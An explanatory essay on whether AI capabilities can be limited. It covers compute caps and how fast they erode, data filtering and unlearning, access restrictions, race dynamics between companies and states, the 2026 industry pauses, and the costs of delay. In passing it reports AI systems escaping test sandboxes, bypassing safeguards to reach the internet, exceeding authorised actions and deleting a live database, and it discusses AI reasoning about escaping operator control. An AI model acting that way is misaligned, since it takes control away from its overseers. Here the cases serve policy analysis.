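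The evidence on learning is more mixed. Language models learned a lot by predicting text that people had already written, which is how one would train a tool. Companies then turned them into agents with further training and extra software. This suggests a system can become quite intelligent before anyone makes it an agent. But the text describes people pursuing goals, and Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after learning only from text. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working.

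The spread of agents is a bigger problem for some designs than others. Drexler always expected people to build agents for particular tasks, and an agent that fixes one fault in a program and then stops would fit his scheme. Aguirre accepts that forgoing AGI would delay some cures, which he calls "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can still get the benefits later if they learn to build AGI safely. Competing developers may be less willing to wait.

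### Can a superhuman skill stay narrow?

A more basic objection from Yudkowsky and Soares is that developers who want superhuman work on a hard problem can't leave out the dangerous abilities. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, another part of the supplement, discusses a proposal they heard from senior people in AI. A company would build a superhumanly persuasive AI and use it only to talk politicians into banning dangerous AI development.

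To change the mind of a politician who is on guard, the system would have to predict many possible reactions and steer the conversation towards an unlikely result. Yudkowsky and Soares think this requires reasoning at least as general as a person's, even though talking sounds like a narrow task. Developers train such a system without designing its inner workings, so they can't ensure that it uses this reasoning only on politicians. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI trained to drive red cars very well will also drive blue ones. A system this capable can probably also work out that escaping its operators' control would serve whatever goals it has.

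Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that usefulness and generality go together. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, did not transform the economy, whereas ChatGPT made people expect a transformation because it could do so many things. An AI that only proved mathematical theorems might well be safe, since a simple program could check the proofs. But they ask which theorem would stop the next developer from building something dangerous, given that "I am safe to use" is not a mathematical statement. They think people who propose such systems imagine a narrow AI when discussing safety and a general one when discussing benefits.

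This is a good objection to plans in which a limited AI saves the world from other AI, but most useful work doesn't have to do that. An antibiotic that saves a hundred thousand lives is worth having even if it does nothing to stop a reckless AI developer. Aguirre notes that narrow AI systems are already superhuman at some kinds of scientific prediction.

The disagreement is sharper over systems that do need general reasoning. Drexler replies that a system with broad knowledge can still be given a bounded task, and that training for efficiency as well as quality will discourage it from wasting effort on anything else. Bengio and colleagues propose separating reasoning from goals, so that a system could understand how to escape without having any reason to. They agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that present training methods may produce unwanted goals, which is why they want to change the methods.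 The main question is whether a system can be very capable at reasoning without having goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that it can, but their paper does not demonstrate it.

The abilities the antibiotic team can do without may depend on how much of the work it gives the AI. Predicting which of a million molecules will kill a bacterium doesn't require understanding people, but inventing a new kind of medicine might require much more general reasoning, and the team could then have trouble checking the result. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that it would be hard to tell whether an AI's blueprint for a radically new technology was safe to build.

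Even a narrow model can need a dangerous ability. The team doesn't need a model that is persuasive, good at hacking or able to plan for months, but it does need one that recognises which compounds poison human cells, so that chemists can reject them. The same ability could also help someone who is looking for a poison. Removing it would make the model unfit for the job, so the team would have to rely on controlling who can use the model.

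## Can a capability limit be set and made to last?

A government that wanted to keep AI below a certain level of ability would have to limit something it can measure or control, rather than ability itself, because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. It could limit the computation that goes into a model, the knowledge in its training text, or the tools and users that developers connect it to after release. All of these limits weaken with time, for different reasons.

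### A ceiling on computation

Computation is the easiest to measure. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ of them (a 4 followed by 24 zeros). A computation that size needs many specialised chips, which very few companies can make.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide ban on using more than an agreed amount of computation to develop an AI system, and negotiations to set up an agency to enforce the ban. Later proposals give figures. Aguirre would start with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any model's output, which was more than anyone had used to train a system when he wrote in March 2025. He would also limit systems to 10²⁰ FLOP per second to stop them from operating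 too quickly. He thinks such caps could prevent a runaway to superintelligence but not every dangerous general system, so he also wants special liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ceiling a thousand times lower. Its draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and, for existing models, any further training above 10²³ FLOP. To train a new model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using the AI they already have.

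Under this treaty nobody could train another DeepSeek-R1 in the same way. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. Officials could still allow exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

Enforcement would work through the chips. Aguirre points out that most modern phones contain hardware that blocks unapproved operating systems. AI chips could use similar hardware to count their own operations, connect only to permitted chips, or stop working when a licence runs out. The hardware could also confirm a chip's rough location. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that returns a coded message within that time must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

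Scher and colleagues would rely at first on inspectors with physical access to the chips. Anyone could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and even at full speed they would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

A cap limits the computation developers use, but the danger depends on how capable the resulting models are. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so developers need less computation each year to build an equally capable model.

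Suppose that with today's methods a dangerous model takes D FLOP to train, and that governments set the cap k times lower, at D/k. If better methods divide the computation needed by g every year, then after t years a dangerous model takes only D/gᵗ. The cap stops working when that amount has fallen to the cap:

D/gᵗ = D/k, so t = ln(k)/ln(g)

A cap set 100 times below the danger level lasts about 4.2 years if g is 3, and 2.6 years if g is 6. Because a cap's duration grows logarithmically with its strictness, governments gain only a little time by making it much stricter. Making the cap ten times stricter adds about two years if g is 3, and one year if g is 10.

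Estimates of g vary. Scher and colleagues use 3, from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of roughly 3 to 4.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at a higher figure. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using the models' scores on 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each family shared the same methods and data. On their scale, multiplying the computation by e (about 2.7) raises ability by 0.168, while better methods raise the ability of leading models by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as multiplying the computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.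 But the estimates from the three families differ widely, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. For the models that made the best use of their computation, rather than the most capable ones, the estimate is about 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

An analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues also work, gives higher estimates still. For each level of ability, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any before. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by about 60 on a weighted average. The paper forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood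 driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

| Yearly factor g | Source | Cap 100 times below danger lasts | Cap 1,000 times below danger lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 20 | MIRI, forecast | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
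| 60 | MIRI, highest estimate | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

These lifetimes are less precise than they look. The estimate of g is uncertain because companies often don't publish how much computation they use, and they can train models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real work. The value of k is at least as uncertain, and if models at the cap turn out to be dangerous already, the cap's lifetime is zero.

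Past progress may also be a poor guide to progress under a cap, because some of the gains came from scaling up. Epoch AI discusses an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Developers therefore get more out of the same invention as their training runs grow, and a cap would stop these further gains.

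A cap would also interfere with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the computation. If nobody could train larger models, developers could distil only from existing ones.

A cap might therefore last longer than the table suggests, but it would be rash to count on that. Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress comes from better data, and a cap would not stop data from improving. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone made training 7.2 times as efficient, which is nearly two years of progress at the rate they usually assume. And some newer models do better by computing for longer before they answer. The draft treaty's limits apply only to training, so they would not cover that computation,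 though Aguirre's caps do.

Governments could keep lowering the cap as methods improved, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If g is 3, the 16 chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would have to fall to five after one year, one or two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually need to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

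Their treaty therefore also restricts research into more capable general AI. The aim is to bring g in the formula down to 1, at which point the cap would last for ever. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and they would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Research limits are also much harder to verify than a count of chips, because a good idea for an algorithm can fit on a sheet of paper.

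Aguirre's plan has no such restriction, so he concedes that a cap would not be useful for very long if the computation needed for the most capable systems falls as fast as it has for image recognition. The computation needed for a given standard of image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. He still wants a cap because it would give people more time. On these estimates, it would probably give them a few years.

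### Keeping knowledge out of a model

A compute cap limits all of a model's abilities, including the chemistry that the antibiotic team needs. Developers can target specific abilities instead by controlling the text used to train the model. Language models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, from text that developers collect from the web. Before pretraining begins, developers can use a program to filter out documents that explain, for example, how to make a biological weapon.

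Dangerous documents are rare, so even a good filter mostly discards harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and the filter catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly discards 1 per cent of the rest. It removes 950 dangerous documents, misses 50, and discards about 10,000 harmless ones. Losing 1 per cent of all text hardly matters if the losses are spread evenly, but they will probably be concentrated in ordinary biology, because it most resembles the dangerous material.

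In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of training data and trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models that relied on safeguards added after pretraining. They also did no worse at unrelated tasks, which is encouraging, but performance on related tasks would matter more to a vaccine researcher.

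The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. A model that has never read a virology paper may still understand one, so filtering works best alongside limits on the model's tools. The filtered models were also small, whereas leading models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. Bostrom's worry that a clever enough system could infer what its makers left out applies more to these larger models.

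Filtering probably suits some dangers better than others. Detailed instructions for making a pathogen are in a fairly distinct set of documents, but hacking draws on software knowledge that programmers use every day. A developer could hardly filter out that knowledge and still have a good programming assistant. Researchers don't yet know which abilities filtering can remove, and finding out is slow and expensive because they have to train a model to test each filter.

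Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already learned it. In a simple version, the developer continues training the model and adjusts its weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

(error on material to keep) − λ × (error on material to forget)

The minus sign rewards the model for getting worse at the dangerous material, while the other term discourages it from getting worse at everything else. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ is too low, the model keeps much of the dangerous knowledge, and if λ is too high, the model loses useful knowledge too.

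Unlearning is quicker than training a new model and makes models safer, but it sacrifices some legitimate uses. It tends to suppress knowledge without fully erasing it, so abilities that seemed gone can partly return when someone trains the model further. This is a serious problem once anyone can download the weights, though it matters little while a company keeps them private. Filtering is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove from a public model.

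In mid-2026, safety researchers judged that developers had many techniques for limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of systems that do safety-critical work, and had made some progress in removing particular dangerous abilities. But they also judged that these methods were not always reliable or competitive in practical use. A developer who uses them may therefore end up with a worse product and still not be sure that it is safe.

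A successful filter doesn't lose its effect as algorithms improve, as a compute cap does, because better algorithms don't add the missing documents to a finished model. But the filter applies only to that model, so if another developer releases an equally capable model trained on unfiltered text, a would-be bioterrorist can use that one.

### Withholding tools and users

A developer who can't or doesn't want to remove a dangerous ability can still restrict what the finished system can access, which engineers call sandboxing. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a company's live database. An agent that could only edit a copy could have made the same mistake without harming the live data.

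Developers can also restrict who uses an ability. OpenAI concluded that the hacking abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the level the company calls "Critical", and began to release the model in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would give the full abilities only to a small group of testers. Anthropic likewise offered the public Claude Fable 5.1, a restricted counterpart to its Mythos 5.1.

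These are access limits, because the restricted ability is still in the model. The testers can therefore use it to find and repair flaws in software, and a company can loosen the restrictions for a hospital's security team or tighten them after an incident, without training a new model. But the protection depends on the screening and on the company's security. In one large competition, people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems. Developers have since made their safeguards much harder to defeat, but skilled attackers still get past them. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without screening.

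Even a perfect access limit would matter less once other developers caught up. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, and their users can remove any screening. A company that restricts a new hacking ability therefore gives defenders perhaps a year at most to repair the flaws the model can find. That may be enough for software, if the people responsible for it get access early and install the repairs quickly. Biological threats can't be fixed as quickly, since developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone who needs it can easily take longer than a year.

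## Can limits survive competition between companies and states?

A company that withholds an ability, or a country that caps computation, restrains only itself. The usual objection to capability limits is that those who hold back lose customers, researchers or military strength to competitors who don't. The people least worried about AI would then control the most powerful systems, and more careful developers and governments would lose their influence over what happens next.

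If this argument is right, holding back is a mistake whatever anyone else does. Whether it is right depends on what the competitors want and believe, and on whether each can check that the others keep their promises.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that people who favour racing to build AGI see two countries as facing this dilemma. If neither country races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In this account, a country gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 2 instead of 0 by racing against one that races, so both race and get 2 each instead of 3.

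A stag hunt is more forgiving. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. If one waits for the stag, the other should wait too, because half a stag is worth more than a hare. If one leaves to catch a hare, the other should do the same, because he can't catch the stag alone. Both outcomes are stable, and the hunters' expectations of each other determine which one they reach.

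Carlsmith argues that a race to superintelligence could be a stag hunt. In his example, if a country races and wins, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction; otherwise, that country leads the world order that follows. If its rival wins, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent; otherwise, the rival leads. If neither races, the chance is 10 per cent, and the resulting order is somewhere between the other two.

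Count extinction as 0, an order the country leads as 1, and a shared order as v. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the country, and holding back is worth 0.9 × v. Holding back is better when

0.9v > 0.5, so v > 0.56 (approximately)

A country that values a shared world at least 56 per cent as much as one it leads should therefore hold back, even without a treaty. But if its rival races, it should race too, because winning would give it a 50 per cent chance of leading the world, while holding back would leave it a 40 per cent chance of living in a world its rival leads.

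To see how much trust this takes, suppose the country values an order led by its rival at 0.5 and a shared order at 0.75, and that if both race, either is equally likely to win. Its prospects are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| Country races | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Holding back leaves the country 0.175 better off than racing would if the rival also holds back, and 0.15 worse off if the rival races. Holding back is therefore the better choice as long as the rival is at least 46 per cent likely to do the same, so the country can have serious doubts about its rival and still be right to wait.

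Hatred can turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the country thinks a world led by its rival is no better than extinction, it values that world at 0, and a shared order halfway between that world and one it leads itself at 0.5. Holding back is then worth at most 0.45, less than the 0.5 from racing.

Cooperation also fails if governments hold certain beliefs. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent whether or not anyone waits will race whatever its rival does, because delay would only lose it the lead. Carlsmith points out that such a government wouldn't even want an agreement under which everyone slowed down. A government that puts the risk at 50 per cent, but thinks waiting wouldn't reduce it, will also race. And a government that is sure its rival will race has a reason to race first, which gives the rival a reason to do the same.

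The danger of a race can also give countries a reason to hold back. If two countries racing at once raised the risk of extinction to 80 per cent, because either one's AI might escape control, racing against a rival that was also racing would be worth only 0.15. A country would then do better to hold back even if its rival raced, and the only stable outcome would be for both to go slowly.

### How competitors trade away safety

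Real competitors choose how careful to be, not just whether to race or hold back, and there are usually more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters and the less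 a team gains by taking fewer precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than seeing another team win. However, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

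s = μ/(en), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

When μ and enmity (e) both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five still run a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

Information makes things worse in most cases. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when μ is 2:

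| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, so it drops its precautions. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

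Both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster, because a weak team that gambles is less likely to win. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. When enmity and μ are both low, making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private. With two teams and both enmity and μ at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if all capabilities are public and 78 per cent if they are private.

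Inspectors can check whether a rival has kept a promise. The teams in the model learn how strong their rivals are, but they make no promises, so the result about information is not an argument against such inspections. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race and note that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

The model also has only one race, which ends with the first powerful AI, and every team judges the risk correctly. Real companies release one AI system after another and can learn from accidents, which is a reason for hope. But they may also underestimate the danger and so be less careful than the teams in the model.

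### Does racing serve a state's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is a bad choice even for a purely self-interested state. They change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma step by step until it becomes a stag hunt.

They begin with the dangers of a race, which include loss of control, attacks on a rival that seems about to build AGI, and a weaker nuclear deterrent, because AI that could find nuclear submarines would undermine the threat of retaliation. They therefore lower the value of a race between two countries from 2 points each to 1. Each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 1 is more than 0 and 4 is more than 3.

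Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether winning the race to AGI would bring the "decisive strategic advantage" that people who favour racing expect, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. A small lead may not be enough. A country with the thirtieth generation of AI might dominate one with the fifteenth, but not one with the twenty-ninth. Rivals can also copy or steal the leader's models, or sabotage its data centres. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might get much further ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its systems. They therefore reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint. Finally, they raise mutual restraint to 5, because countries that cooperate could reduce the risks together and would be less likely to fight. With these values, each country does best by holding back if the other does.

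That last step is the least secure, because five points is the value of cooperation that works, and a government also has to consider that its rival might sign an agreement and secretly break it. But the tables also overvalue racing alone. They don't subtract anything for its dangers, even though a country can lose control of its AI without any competitor. Carlsmith's example does account for this.

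In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that a race between countries had not yet begun, because governments were spending little on the most advanced AI, researchers were still moving between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rivals more likely to do the same. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race.

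The main reply is that restraint could help authoritarian states. If democracies are ahead, many kinds of restraint would shrink or erase their lead, and an authoritarian government that overtook them might use AI to make its power permanent. Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, likewise writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI at all either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

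The risk that an autocracy will overtake a democracy in AI is a strong argument against the democracy stopping development alone and permanently, because any lead eventually runs out. It is a much weaker argument against using part of a lead to work on safety, because a democracy that wins the race and then loses control of its AI hasn't protected anyone from tyranny. The risk also doesn't count against an agreement that binds both sides, if each can verify that the other is complying.

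### Slowing down alone

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for a company or country to restrain itself without waiting for others. It can "burn a lead", going more slowly while staying ahead, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Burning a lead works only until the lead runs out. Dropping out leaves the remaining competitors as dangerous as before, though a developer that drops out can still do safety research and share it.

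In February 2026 Anthropic limited itself to the first option. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under its new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely follows the reasoning of the objection. It also makes the promise least likely to apply in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners.

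Amodei said in a post that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and he thought this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The post is quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the sceptical technology newsletter techtrenches.dev.

OpenAI slowed down after accidents. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,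 WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

By then people inside the industry were asking for a general slowdown. Employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier", and Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up.

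On 30 November Anthropic announced its own delay, of at least six weeks. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January, and that Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted this. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from expanding the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were making the same move. Smaller experiments continued. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable.

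These pauses show that some restraint is possible despite competition. Two of the leading companies slowed parts of their work while their rivals carried on, and both acknowledged that this weakened their competitive position. But the pauses with known dates lasted only weeks, and the companies kept selling AI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models in November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day it announced the delay, but this may not show that investors were unworried, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

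Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic slowed down. techtrenches.dev notes that nobody outside the company saw the training run's original date or will see the run begin. The 14-day wait exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as that. The newsletter still believes there was some delay, because the company had already mentioned one in its prospectus for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk.

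Even if the leading companies honored a pause, it would not cover the makers of models that anyone can download. If those models are about four months behind, as the shorter estimates suggest, a company that paused for four months could lose its whole lead over them.

### The same rule for every company

A rule that applies to every company removes much of this problem within one country. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such rules because governments already have similar institutions. An aviation regulator decides whether a new aircraft is safe without building aircraft, and manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could similarly require companies to show that a model would be safe before they train it, without making them reveal their methods to competitors.

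In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for a law of this sort. One would extend the 14-day wait to other companies and lengthen it to about 60 to 90 days. Developers would have to wait that long before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. This would give human researchers time to study the new model, according to the Japanese news site Mynavi News (*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Regulators could also stop companies from training or deploying a model whose safety and security didn't match its capabilities. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed that of humans.

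Companies have mixed motives for asking for such laws. A company that fears falling behind if it acts alone has an honest reason to want a rule for everyone. A large company may also be able to afford compliance more easily than a small one. The rule could still be good, but legislators shouldn't let the companies that ask for it write the details.

Washington had not passed such a law by the beginning of December. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. The White House was then planning to vet the most advanced models before their general release. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal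 controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Days earlier, Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". At the end of November, Lotz reported that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

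### Rivals who don't trust each other

A national law does not bind foreign competitors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is the main weakness of Amodei's plan. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also expects the right choices to make the risks very small. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies that reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would need an agreement with China.

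He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. This is a sensible way to play a stag hunt, since it begins by cooperating and has a plan for a rival that doesn't. The longer the talks last, the more of its lead the United States loses if they fail. His disagreement with Amodei is largely about how much time safety research needs. A national slowdown might provide much of that time if two years would be enough, but no country has a large enough lead to provide fifteen.

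In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither measure limits what anyone may build, but a working channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it might help officials learn to trust each other.

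An international regulator would be harder to set up than a national one because there may be no neutral people to run it. Suppose an American company has to show international inspectors how its next model works before it can train it. If some of those inspectors are Chinese, or secretly report to China, the American government will assume that China will soon have the company's methods. Carlsmith thinks this problem could prevent an agreement even between governments that both want one. The governments could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, but then the leading country would have to give up its lead. They could also ban all new systems instead of approving some, but that would be harder to sustain.

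### What inspectors could detect

Any agreement between rivals depends on verification, which means checking that each side keeps its promises. As with a compute cap, inspectors would start with the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes the best ones, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Developers usually train leading models in huge data centres that use a great deal of electricity. A country could hide a few chips, but it would struggle to hide the largest data centres or replace suppliers that had agreed not to sell to it.

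Research on better methods is harder to detect, and a government could continue it in secret with chips that inspectors had missed. Carlsmith compares this to the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacked effective verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years despite the treaty.

Better methods also help a cheat catch up, because they reduce the computation needed for a given performance, which is also why they weaken a fixed compute cap. Carlsmith uses an estimate that this requirement halves every eight months. If everyone else stopped, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computation would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause, because fewer people would be working on AI, with fewer chips. It might also be faster if AI did more of the research.

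If governments can't check on each other's research, they may race in secret even while keeping to a limit on chips. Each might prefer that everyone stopped, but expect the others to continue. To rule this out, inspectors would have to monitor what scientists were working on throughout the world. Carlsmith finds that level of surveillance frightening in itself.

Inspectors can report a violation, but somebody else has to respond to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Others have proposed deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, covertly at first and with missiles as a last resort. Deterrence needs no trust, and it could slow the largest projects for a time. But it works only if both governments know what would trigger an attack and believe that the other will act. If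 data centres became too secure for covert sabotage, only the missiles would be left, and a mistaken report about what a rival was training could start a war. Deterrence would also do little to stop research on better methods, which doesn't depend on a few large data centres. Carlsmith suggests that countries could build approved data centres where their rivals could destroy them if an agreement broke down.

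He doubts that a pause could last decades, and a main reason is that some research could go on unseen. He thinks a large group of determined countries could use chip controls to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world.

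## What is lost by holding AI back?

A slowdown delays the benefits of stronger AI, and some people die before those benefits arrive. A limit on what a particular system can do deprives its users of an ability for as long as the limit lasts, however fast AI is improving elsewhere. The antibiotic team might wait five extra years for a better model, or get the model on time and find that it won't answer questions about toxins.

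### The price of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait for superintelligence if only the interests of those alive today count. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who put the gun down would be safe.

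In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A safe superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, an immediate launch lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97 per cent

This figure assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

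The model so far allows only a choice between now and never. Bostrom then lets safety research remove a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at a constant rate. These are some of the delays that give the longest average life:

| Fraction of risk removed each year | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
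| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

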